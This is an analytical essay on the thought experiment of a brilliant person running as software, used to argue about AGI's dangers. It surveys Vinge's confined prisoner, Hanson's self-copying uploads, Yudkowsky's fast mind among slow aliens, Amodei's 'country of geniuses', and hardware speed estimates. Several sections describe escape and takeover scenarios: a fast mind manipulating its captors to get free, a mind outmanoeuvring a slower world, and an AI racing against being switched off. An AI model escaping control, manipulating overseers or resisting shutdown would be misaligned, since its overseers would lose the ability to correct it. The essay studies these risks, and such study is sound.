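# A brilliant person copied into software: a thought experiment about the dangers and benefits of artificial general intelligence

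## What is the thought experiment, and what does it ask us to assume?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can. This thought experiment explores its dangers and benefits by starting with a very capable human being and changing that person's circumstances. This is a more modest starting point than superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human one, which discussions of AGI often turn to quickly. Claims about such a mind are hard to check because nobody has observed one.

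The thought experiment asks us to imagine the most capable person possible, someone who could match the best physicists, programmers, investors and negotiators alive. This person exists as a program on computers, with the same knowledge and way of thinking but no biological body. The program has all the money, equipment and computing power it can use, and unrestricted internet access. The question is what this digital person could accomplish in a year. Proponents expect the answer to be an enormous amount, for good or for ill. They then argue that an AGI would resemble the digital person in the ways that lead to this answer, so it could accomplish an enormous amount too. The details vary between authors, but the thought experiment is attractive because it doesn't require a mind that humans could not understand.

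### The four stipulations

The story makes four assumptions. Two describe the mind itself, which has the highest human ability and is software. The other two describe its situation, in which it has unlimited resources and unrestricted internet access. A real AI system could have the ability without the situation, because a developer can build a very able program and give it no money or network connection.

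"Highest human ability" limits the digital person to thoughts that some human could have had. The phrase could mean one exceptional individual, blind spots included, or a composite who matches the best specialist in every field, which is a much stronger assumption. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the phrase "human-level intelligence" on the grounds that people differ widely in upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and that no agreed method exists for combining their abilities into one score. Identifying the "most capable" individual seems to require such a score. This problem is probably manageable here, because the argument only requires the digital person to be outstanding at the particular things that bring power or usefulness, such as research and persuasion, and observers can judge each of those separately.

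Running as software removes limits that come with a body, though it doesn't make the person any cleverer. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern considers a chamber, borrowed from an anime, that gives its occupant extra time while little time passes outside. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it, partly because a human would suffer severe penalties for using it. For an emulated brain, most of those penalties disappear or have remedies, so the extra time is much more valuable. Software can also run faster on faster hardware, an option a biological brain doesn't have.

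The thought experiment also assumes that the digital person can be copied. A copy is one running instance of the same mind, and many can run at once. Kent (2019) argues in *Replication Ethics* that scanning a brain would very plausibly take far more resources than duplicating the resulting software, and that any work to make the program more efficient needs doing only once, however many copies benefit. Each copy still needs hardware to run on. Kent imagines sealed-off copies that receive identical inputs and so live identical lives, but the digital person's copies would be online, reading different pages and talking to different people, so they would start to diverge almost at once.

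"Unlimited resources" cannot be literal, because with unlimited money and machinery even a mediocre person could do extraordinary things, and the digital person's ability would explain nothing. It is more useful to assume that the digital person is never limited by a lack of resources. This still doesn't specify where the resources come from. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* argues that AI systems of roughly human ability could be smart enough to kill everyone by running many fast copies of themselves, provided they first take over their servers and spend enough computing power. The thought experiment assumes the digital person already has the resources those systems would have to obtain.

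Internet access lets the digital person write to people, hire them, buy things and run code on other machines. *Memetic Judo #2*, a list of ways in which a program without a body could affect the world, answers the objection that such a program has no hands with Karl von Wendt's reply that a human dictator could not invade other countries on his own either. The reply shows that large effects do not require a body of one's own. It is less useful for explaining how a newcomer gets others to act, since a dictator already commands people who obey, while the digital person starts with a bank account and an internet connection.

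### The argument in numbered steps

1. A person of the highest human ability is already formidable, even with an ordinary body and ordinary means.
2. Running as software removes certain human limits, such as the fixed speed of thought and the impossibility of being in two places at once.
3. Resources and internet access let that ability act on the world.
4. An AGI would share these features.
5. So an AGI could do great harm or great good.

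The first three steps concern only the digital person, and all three could be true even if the fourth is false. Critics can therefore reject the argument at different points. Someone who thinks that intelligence gives little power will reject the opening premise. Someone who thinks that laboratories, factories and institutions limit how fast things happen can agree that the digital person thinks very fast but deny that much more gets done. A third critic might accept everything about the digital person and say that AI systems are too unlike a person for any of it to matter.

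Defenders of the thought experiment can sometimes make up for a weakness in one premise by relying more on another. Even if a single genius is less formidable than people suppose, a hundred thousand tireless copies might still be formidable. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* makes roughly this argument. But adding more copies doesn't answer a critic who doubts that AGI would resemble a copied person.

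### Ability and motive

The word "could" in the conclusion is important. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* gives the example of a person who can imagine running every business in the world and keeping the profits, but can actually run only a very small fraction of them. A more capable agent could run more. Greater ability enlarges the set of futures an agent can bring about, but does not determine which one will happen. For example, knowing that a locksmith can open most of the doors on a street is not enough to predict whether there will be a burglary.

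The thought experiment describes what a digital person could do, but predicting what they would do requires a further assumption about whether their goals are good. For AI systems, this is a question of alignment, the degree to which a system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend. Anyone who concludes from the thought experiment that AGI will be a catastrophe has assumed bad or careless goals, while anyone who concludes that it will cure most diseases has assumed good ones. Readers can easily make such an assumption without noticing, because the story is about a human being and they imagine that person's character, perhaps as a kindly scientist or a ruthless tycoon.

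The claim about ability is useful even without the claim about motive. If it is right, an AGI's goals and decisions about what to connect it to matter a great deal, whereas if it is wrong, even an AGI with hostile goals might do little harm.

### How closely an AGI would match the digital person

A system can count as an AGI and still be much less capable than the digital person. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require that an AGI match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They specify that this does not mean the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted areas, including on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and the long-term storage of new information. They leave out physical abilities such as motor skills. A system could therefore score 100% on their scale and think about as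 well as a competent graduate.

The premise that an AGI would share the digital person's features does not follow from the definition of AGI. A proponent must also assume either that AI systems would go on to reach the top of the human range, or that their speed and numbers would compensate for falling short of it.

Some researchers reject the human standard altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so it cannot be used to define general intelligence. The paper favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The thought experiment still mostly works under this objection, since it needs a set of powerful abilities, whether or not they count as "general".

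Calling a model AGI does little to establish which of the digital person's features it has, and the argument depends on those features. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang stated that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test.

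### Whole brain emulation, and why the argument can do without it

The most literal way to turn a person into software would be whole brain emulation, a hypothetical program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. People also call such a program an upload. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes one possible procedure. Technicians freeze a brain and analyse it layer by layer, recording the neurons and how they connect. They then load this information into a computer model that includes an accurate account of how neurons behave. If each part of the model gives the same outputs as its biological original for the same inputs, the whole should behave as the brain did. Chalmers acknowledges that this assumes the behaviour of neurons is computable.

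What the program could do does not depend on whether it would be conscious or the same person as the original. Those questions matter a great deal to anyone considering the procedure. Chalmers thinks consciousness would probably survive the process, but he is unsure whether identity would.

An emulation differs from a program that only imitates someone. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the inner workings that produce them, and an emulation if it matches the outputs because it reproduces those workings at some chosen level of physical detail. The report's example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will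 most likely make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

By this standard, the "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford University announced in November 2026 looks like a simulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, and such non-invasive imaging cannot distinguish individual neurons.

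Emulation of a human is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had yet recorded the activity of more than 90% of an organism's neurons at once, and that work on mouse and human brains remained at the proof-of-concept stage. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems described a virtual fly whose body is guided by a model of about 140,000 neurons, but its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Schons's optimistic guess, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, is that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years, and cost tens of billions of dollars. Schons expects it to be a generic brain pieced together from many sources, without any particular person's memories.

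None of this undermines the argument, because it uses emulation only as a supposition. Kent likewise lists serious doubts about whether emulation will ever work, then sets them aside, partly because his questions would arise for any AI that people can replicate. The supposition provides a clear case of a program with human ability, since a program that reproduces a brilliant person's brain has that ability by construction. The argument then needs only that some program, built by any method, have comparable ability.

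AGI will probably be built by some method other than copying a human brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, concludes that human emulation is unlikely to arrive before AGI. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, who judged machine-learning systems more likely than brain simulations to be the first computer systems with subjective experience.

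### What an argument from analogy can establish

If the first AGI is a machine-learning system, the step from the digital person to AGI is an argument from analogy. In this kind of argument, one thing has a certain power because of certain features, and we infer that another thing with the same features has that power too. The inference holds only if both things have those features and the features are what produce the power in the familiar case.

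Chalmers points out that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, because wetness takes more than the right pattern of events, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being one depends only on how the parts are organised. Solving problems seems to be like being a computer in this respect, since whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what produced it. So conclusions about what a great many fast problem-solvers could work out should apply to any software that solves the same problems, whether or not it emulates a brain.

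Much else about the digital person, such as its motives, loyalties and childhood, comes from its being a particular human. The analogy doesn't show whether an AGI would have counterparts of these, so each one needs its own evidence.

The story assumes, without listing it, that the copied person can keep learning. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that most demonstrations of brain emulation so far hold the connections between neurons fixed. An emulation built that way could not form new memories and might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. A genius in that condition would achieve very little, however large the budget, so "highest human ability" has to include the ability to keep learning. An AGI must also have this ability for the comparison to hold.

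Similar behaviour can also mislead people about what two systems have in common. Two weeks after Eon Systems announced its fly, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington released a preprint on what they call a "digital sphinx". The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that they connected a simulated nematode worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to make it walk. The system contained no fly brain, so anyone who had inferred one from the fly's gait would have been wrong. Similarly, if an AI system equals the digital person on a set of tests, its scores are good evidence about those tasks and others close to them, but much weaker evidence about how it would behave in unfamiliar situations.

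## Who has made this argument, and in what versions?

People have used versions of this thought experiment for different purposes since at least the early 1990s. One version responds to the idea that people could safely lock up a superhuman machine, another is a forecast about wages, and a recent one is posed as a problem for a national security adviser. An author's assumptions about the mind usually depend on what the author wants to show, so an objection that defeats one version may not affect another.

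### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create an intelligence greater than their own. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, prepared the essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He drew on an idea that the statistician I. J. Good had published in the 1960s. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and so on. Good added the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence, that the machine would no more be a human tool than people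 are the tools of rabbits.

Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had argued that people could use such machines safely if they confined them physically or built rules into them. Vinge answers the first proposal with a thought experiment. He asks readers to imagine being confined to their own house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He has "little doubt" that within some years of their own time, the readers would come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set them free.

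The prisoner in Vinge's example has the reader's own intelligence, no copies, no money and hardly any connection to the world. The only advantage Vinge adds is speed. He calls this kind of mind, human in quality but faster, "weakly superhuman".

At a speed-up of a million, a year of subjective time lasts about 32 seconds outside. Ten years in the house are a little over five minutes for the masters, which is long enough for them to read a message and perhaps answer it. The prisoner could not wear them down by talking, because every minute they spent reading would mean nearly two years of waiting. The prisoner's advantage would be having years to prepare each message, while the masters would have to judge it at their ordinary pace.

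If escape took many messages, it would also depend on how long the prisoner could last. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman entity would burn out in a few weeks of outside time. At his speed-up, three weeks equal about 57,000 years of thought, more than ten times the length of recorded history, so anything with a human psychology seems likely to burn out sooner.

Vinge doesn't argue in any detail that the prisoner would succeed. His example is most convincing against captors who want to use what the prisoner produces, as Drexler's plan required. Captors who ignored all the prisoner's advice would be much safer, but they would get nothing from having the prisoner. The example also relies on the prisoner wanting to escape, as most readers would if they were locked in a house, but a machine might lack that motive.

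Vinge answered Drexler's second proposal separately. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous machines. He still found the idea of a safe machine wonderful, and imagined a willing servant with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, which could grant every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over.

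Vinge also doubted that a fast human was the right model for what was coming. A "strongly superhuman" mind would be better in kind, and he used the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed to suggest that speed alone would not produce one. Most speculation about superintelligence seemed to him to rest on the weak version, but he expected the best guesses about the future to come from thinking about the strong one. The person in the house was therefore a minimum case for Vinge, since confinement that would fail against someone like the reader would presumably also fail against a better mind.

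### Workers who can copy themselves

A year later, Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, published *If Uploads Come First* in the magazine Extropy (1994). He asked what human minds in software would do to an economy. He supposed that designing intelligence from scratch would be extremely hard, so computers might match the brain's computing power well before anyone could write a program as intelligent as a person. In that case, copying a brain, by a procedure much like the one Chalmers describes, could come first. Hanson compares this to porting software, where a programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding how it works, as long as they understand the language it was written in.

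The uploads in Hanson's version are people with ordinary motives and a trade, and they need not be geniuses. He thought that even crude fingers and eyes would let them earn a living at work such as mathematics or writing novels. Investors would then have a reason to pay for more of them, and Hanson expected a sharp transition on the day this investment began.

Hanson thought the most dramatic consequences would come from copying. A new human worker takes decades to raise and train, but a copy of a trained upload can start work at once. His main example is a contract lawyer who has no particular wish for more people like herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her spouse, job and possessions, and the copy would start with none of these. Hanson thought she might well agree if she expected the copy's life to be worth living. If wages were high enough, the copy could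 borrow the cost of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings, so nobody would need to give it money.

The lawyer would therefore go on agreeing to copies for as long as

expected wage ≥ loan repayments + the lowest income she would accept.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, the hardware costs $10,000 a year to repay, and the uploaded lawyer would accept a life on $20,000. She would keep agreeing to be copied until the wage fell to about $30,000. A lawyer who wouldn't work for less than $60,000 would have left the trade long before then. Other lawyers could not prevent this by refusing to copy themselves, since a few willing uploads would be enough. Hanson concludes that there would be more contract lawyers than before, but many of the original ones would have lost their work, and a large fraction of the profession would be copies of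 one person.

The same reasoning applies to trades no upload has experience in. A copy could borrow money to learn the trade, and its own copies could share the cost, much as a software company recovers the cost of writing a program by selling it many times. Hanson expected total wealth to rise while wages per person fell, for ordinary humans as well as uploads. Wages would stop falling when hardly any capable upload thought another copy worth making, or when the copies could no longer cover their running costs.

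Hanson argues that the process would continue even though few people today would choose to work for bare subsistence, because the population's values would change. Uploads willing to copy themselves at low wages would soon outnumber those who were not. This could happen as fast as factories could build hardware, rather than over human generations. So even if every original upload had familiar human preferences, the later population might not share them in the same proportions.

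Speed matters less in this version than in Vinge's. Hanson expected early uploads to work mostly with ordinary people and with machinery built for human speeds, so extra speed might not be worth the cost of faster hardware. It would become more worthwhile as uploads came to work mainly with each other. Hanson also describes very fast uploads, including one with a body 7 millimetres tall that moves and thinks about 260 times faster than a human.

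Hanson also worried that uploads might go mad, or lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or thousand years of subjective time. Vinge's few weeks at a million times human speed would be far longer, amounting to tens of thousands of subjective years. But an upload could save a backup while still young and restart from it, so this limit need not restrict how much work its copies could do.

The dangers in the essay are mostly economic, and some fall on the uploads. A thief who stole one copy could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. Hanson nonetheless wrote that the scenario excited him, and he did not present it as a warning. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew a more alarming conclusion in an interview excerpted on Podchaser, arguing that AIs no more capable than humans could take over the world if there were enough of them.

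The condition in Hanson's title now looks unlikely to hold, since machine-learning systems are well ahead of brain emulation. Part of his argument still applies to them, because developers can also train a model once and run many copies. The part about the lawyer's consent applies less easily. She won't work below a certain income, whereas a company running copies of a model only has to cover their running costs, unless it chooses to give the model a say. Competition could therefore push the price of the work lower than it would with Hanson's uploads.

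### One person among slow aliens

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on superintelligent AI, has used the thought experiment to explain why he expects such AI to be deadly. Early in 2023 he took questions for the podcast Bankless. According to the published *Transcript*, one listener questioned his account of how an AI might destroy humanity because the AI relied on people to do its physical work. Yudkowsky replied by describing an alien civilisation of a billion copies of John von Neumann, the twentieth-century mathematician famous for the speed and range of his thinking, all running at 10,000 times human speed and connected to the internet from the start. Many people would be happy to help them, he said, but because humans are "glacially slow", they would want to build a physical presence of their own rather than depend on human hands.

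At that speed-up, a year of thought takes about 53 minutes, so a next-day delivery would feel like it took 27 years. The aliens would therefore want faster infrastructure, but they would have to wait for the first of it because they would start with only human hands and human machines.

In March 2023, Yudkowsky presented a more personal version in *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He began with the whole Earth in a jar, connected to the aliens' internet and running so fast that humanity gets a hundred years to think for every alien hour. That is a speed-up of nearly 900,000, close to Vinge's million. He then asked Fridman to imagine being in the box himself, still the same person but immortal, very fast, as smart as von Neumann and able to make copies of himself. In this scenario, the slow aliens outside keep factory farms, and Fridman wants the farms closed. Yudkowsky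 asked him how he would go about changing the aliens' world.

Yudkowsky wanted to convey what it means to be in conflict with something smarter than oneself. This is hard to explain directly, because a listener who could predict the smarter side's plans would be about as smart as that side. He avoided the problem by making his listener, Fridman, the stronger side. Fridman could see the aliens' slow reactions from the faster mind's point of view, and then consider that humans would be in the aliens' position with a real AI.

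Fridman found it hard to stay in the role. When he talked about manipulating "the humans", Yudkowsky had to remind him that he was the human and the others were aliens. Fridman also brought up killing people who were prone to violence, and Yudkowsky told him that he didn't have to imagine killing anyone if he could find another way. Fridman seemed reluctant to plan the takeover of a world without first asking what harm it would do. Yudkowsky had given him a sympathetic goal and let him keep his conscience, probably to prevent such worries, but a person with a conscience will still worry about harming the aliens.

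This made the conversation frustrating, though Fridman's hesitation was relevant. The exercise was supposed to be about ability, but he kept letting his own motives shape his answers. Had he been willing to act, he would have changed the aliens' world to suit his values, and they would have been in trouble even though he meant well. In Yudkowsky's example of factory farms, many people would approve of closing the farms, but the aliens who run them presumably would not.

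Fridman had another reason to resist the picture of a human among aliens. Later in the conversation, he said that AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing and asked whether something deeply human might come with it. Yudkowsky regarded the writing as only a shadow of humanity. He argued that a system trained to predict human text need not be human inside, just as a skilled actor need not be the character. Anyone who agrees with Fridman will find the alien setting misleading. Some listeners preferred to imagine a very fast von Neumann in a box in an ordinary human world, and thought he would probably see the people outside as his own kind.

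Other listeners wondered why an immortal mind would be in a hurry. Program code has no obvious lifespan, so the mind could wait for the aliens to catch up. Fridman would have a reason to hurry because animals in the factory farms would suffer for as long as he waited, and at his speed each day would feel very long. An AI would need its own reason to hurry, such as a deadline or a fear that someone would switch it off.

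The LessWrong post *why eliezer should agree to a follow up interview with lex* quotes Yudkowsky as saying near the end of the interview that he worried he had left many fundamental questions unanswered. A commenter there thought that none of the analogies had been accurate and that both men had struggled to understand each other. Others who heard the episode suggested that Yudkowsky could have offered Fridman a few possible plans to choose from, since few people invent good ones on the spot. The method is limited because it depends on the listener thinking of a plan, and a listener's failure to do so is little evidence of what a von Neumann with centuries to think would come up with.

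### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, replaces the single person with a whole population. He set out a definition of "powerful AI" in October 2024, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and repeated it in January 2026. As Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives it, powerful AI is a model, probably similar in form to today's language models, with six properties:

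1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
2. It has every interface that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control, and internet access. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people, with more skill than the most capable humans.
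3. It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and complete them on its own, asking for clarification when necessary, as a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design new ones for its own use.
5. The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The physical world, or other software, may respond too slowly for the copies to make full use of that speed.
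6. The copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a much higher standard than the one Hendrycks and colleagues use, which defines AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult. Amodei also gives reasons for some of the features that the thought experiment simply assumes the digital person has. For example, training a model takes so much hardware that its developer can later use the same machines to run a very large number of copies.

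Amodei's first essay uses the definition to describe what AI could do for health, prosperity and peace. His second uses it to describe risks and develops the comparison with a country. He asks readers to suppose that a literal country appears around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants who are all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. The reader, as national security adviser to a major state, has to decide what to worry about.

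Amodei is slightly inconsistent about this country's speed. He writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, which is above the range in his own definition, but then assumes the country can take only ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Even at the lower speed, its 50 million inhabitants could do as much thinking in a year as 500 million people.

He lists five worries for the adviser. The first is that the country might have hostile goals and be able to dominate the world through weapons, cyber operations, influence or manufacturing. The second is that the inhabitants might follow instructions like mercenaries, and terrorists or other destructive people might use them. The third is that a dictator or a rogue company might control the country and use it to seize power. The fourth is that the country might take part peacefully in the world economy but be so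 productive that it causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth in a few hands. The fifth is that rapid changes brought by the new technology and productivity might destabilise the world.

Only the first of Amodei's worries requires the geniuses to have bad goals of their own. Obedience makes the second and third worse, because an obedient country of geniuses is more useful to a terrorist or a dictator. The fourth is close to what Hanson described in 1994, with geniuses in place of contract lawyers. A reader who is confident that AI systems will do as they are told has therefore answered only part of Amodei's argument. The same confidence would remove most of the force of Vinge's example, which depends on the prisoner wanting to leave the house.

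Amodei says his own analogy is imperfect because a human country contains people with broadly familiar desires, while his geniuses could be anything from completely pliant to strange and alien. He thinks the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and that the key question is whether it would choose to. He rejects both the view that AI systems could never do this unprompted and the view that their training will inevitably make them seek power.

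Like Yudkowsky, Amodei considers the objection that minds without bodies could not do much. He answers that such minds could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the development of new ones. He is also less sure than Yudkowsky that they would need a physical presence, since people already do a lot for others they have never met.

Some readers thought the size of the country suspiciously convenient. They argued that humanity might plausibly overcome fifty million geniuses working at ten times human speed, but would have no chance against the trillions of much faster minds that could follow. Defenders of the comparison replied that the figures roughly match existing plans for data centres, and that a larger population would have to come after a smaller one. This reply seems right, since a state would have to cope with the country before it could face anything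 bigger, but coping with the country would not prove that it could manage what came next.

### The assumptions side by side

Over three decades, the imagined mind has gained far more access to the world. In 1993 the question was whether people could confine a superhuman machine, and Vinge imagined one with as little outside contact as possible. Amodei's definition includes internet access. Over the same period, the assumed speed has fallen from a million times human speed to between 10 and 100 times, and the number of minds has risen from one to millions.

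None of these authors gives the minds in their version the unlimited resources that the digital person has, so those minds must obtain most of what they need. Hanson's copies borrow money to buy their hardware, Yudkowsky's aliens have to build their own infrastructure, and Amodei's geniuses depend on a data centre that somebody else has paid for.

| Version | Ability | Speed | Number | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
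| Vinge, 1993 | The reader's own | 1,000,000 times the masters' | One | Limited data, through the masters |
| Hanson, 1994 | Ordinary skilled workers | Variable; about 260 times human in one example | As many as wages can support | Paid work, through crude or artificial bodies |
| Yudkowsky on Bankless (*Transcript*), 2023 | John von Neumann | 10,000 times human | A billion | Internet from the start |
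| Yudkowsky to Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast), 2023 | Fridman, but as smart as von Neumann | Very fast | One, able to make copies | The aliens' internet |
| Amodei's definition, 2024 | Above a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | 10 to 100 times human | Millions | Internet, remote-work tools, robots and laboratories |
| Amodei's country, 2026 | Far above any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist | Ten actions for each human one | 50 million | As in the definition |

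## How fast could the digital person think, and how many copies could run?

Most of the speeds and numbers of copies in these versions are assumptions chosen to suit the author's point. The speeds and numbers a digital mind could reach depend on hardware, and estimates based on hardware give quite different results for speed than for number of copies.

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) sorts the advantages of being software into four groups. Hardware advantages come from moving to a faster or larger computer. Self-improvement advantages come from access to one's own code, which a mind could edit to think more efficiently or to get rid of boredom. Co-operative advantages include copying and the direct transfer of skills. The fourth group comes from human handicaps a designer could leave out, such as biased reasoning.

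The digital person can count on only some of these advantages. A copied human keeps the original's biases, and Sotala thinks uploads may find it hard to modify themselves if nobody yet fully understands the brain. Faster hardware and copying don't require that understanding.

Hanson proposed restarting the digital person from a backup as protection against madness. The researcher Carl Shulman, in work that Sotala cites, suggests that restarting from a rested backup would also deal with ordinary tiredness. A worker who never stopped would put in 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, even without a speed-up. But the backup would remember none of the work done since it was made, so it would have to rely on notes.

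### Subjective time

At a speed-up of 100, a calendar day holds 100 days of thought and a year of thought takes 365 ÷ 100 days. The same arithmetic gives the other rows here:

| Speed-up | Thought in one calendar day | Calendar time for a year of thought | How long a one-minute wait feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 36.5 days | 10 minutes |
| 100 | About 3 months | 3.7 days | 1 hour 40 minutes |
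| 10,000 | About 27 years | 53 minutes | A week |
| 1,000,000 | About 2,700 years | 32 seconds | Nearly 2 years |

At 10 times human speed, the digital person could still talk to people, with some patience. At 10,000 times, waiting one minute for a reply would feel like waiting about a week.

Small differences in speed also add up. Sotala points out that a mind only 10% faster than a rival gains more than a month of extra thinking every year, and he concludes that it would outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources. That seems too strong as a general rule. The extra month helps when the winner is whoever finishes thinking first, but many contests depend on something else, such as when a shipment arrives.

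Faster computers could also shorten the time needed to design the next ones. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are programs running on the newest computers, then the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, the speed would grow without limit within four years.

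Physics rules out an infinite speed-up, as Chalmers says, and manufacturing would slow progress long before physical limits did. Suppose that each new generation of chips, once designed, takes one calendar year to build (an invented figure), however fast the designers think. Ten years would then allow about six doublings, for a speed-up of 64. That is a large increase, but it is ordinary exponential growth rather than an explosion.

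Like Vinge, Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so the digital person's intelligence can stay at the top of the human range while its thinking speed varies.

### Where the figure of 10,000 comes from

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives an argument for a speed-up of 10,000. Transistors, the switches in a computer chip, can turn on and off billions of times a second. Even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Taking one billion for the transistors:

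1,000,000,000 switches per second ÷ 100 spikes per second = 10,000,000 switches per spike

Then suppose that reproducing the effect of one spike takes 1,000 switches in a row, each depending on the one before:

10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

The speed-up depends on the assumed 1,000 steps. If the true number were 100,000, the speed-up would be 100. The supplement argues that 1,000 is generous, because it would mean that a spike's strength changed a thousand times along its route in ways that no fixed circuit could shortcut. The figure doesn't include computing whether a neuron fires, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that required many more than a thousand sequential steps, because brains mostly work in parallel.

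They present the result as a bound on one aspect of what physics allows, and disclaim any prediction about simulating neurons in chemical detail. It is reasonable as such a bound, but it tells us little about what anyone could build or afford. They assume that each neuron's state takes hundreds of transistors. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so it would take tens of trillions of transistors before counting the connections between them. The simplest device described in the supplement also has its rules wired in, so it couldn't learn, which the digital person must be able to do.

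A machine that learns must store what it has learnt and fetch it when needed, and this memory traffic already limits AI systems. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. The model has a trillion parameters, the stored numbers that hold what it has learnt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips must read the parameters from memory again for each one. The parameters fill 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so each token takes at least 0.87 milliseconds. A transistor switching a billion times a second could switch 870,000 times in that interval.

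### How fast AI systems run now

Speech is the most convenient common measure of how fast a person and a model think. People talk at about 150 words a minute, or a little over three tokens a second. Epoch AI checked several leading models of spring 2026 and found that GPT-5.5 wrote about 30 to 35 tokens a second, Claude Opus 4.7 about 40 to 45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 50 to 60. These rates are roughly 10 to 18 times the speed of speech.

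Providers also sell faster service, and Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) bases its speed targets on what they offer. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, the targets are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, and the highest is about 54 times the speed of speech. For gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller model, the targets go up to 2,000 tokens a second, or about 600 times the speed of speech.

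By this measure, AI models have reached both speeds Amodei mentions, ten times human speed and hundreds of times. In spring 2026, a leading model ran at about ten times for an ordinary customer. The speeds in the hundreds come from small models on fast hardware.

The comparison with speech is rough, because a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning on a question that a person settles at a glance, and a person may spend an afternoon on one sentence. The comparison doesn't work for reading, because the chips can process a whole input at once. Epoch AI calculates that 8,000 tokens of input (about 6,000 words) take around a millisecond of the rack's computing time. A person reading 250 words a minute would take 24 minutes. Even if queues and inefficiencies stretched the millisecond to a second, the model would read about 1,400 times as fast as the person, while writing only ten times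 as fast.

A speed-up of 10,000 in writing would mean about 33,000 tokens a second. To read Kimi K2.6's parameters that often, a system would need the memory bandwidth of 29 racks, all working on one copy and splitting the job perfectly, which they wouldn't do in practice. When Epoch AI compared its calculations with real test runs, it found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step on top of the time spent reading memory. That delay alone would limit a single copy to 200 steps a second. A common technique, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check at once, roughly triples output, but that is still far below 33,000 tokens a second. More of the same chips will therefore not produce Yudkowsky's speed-up of 10,000, though circuits of a different design might.

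### Dividing computation by the needs of one copy

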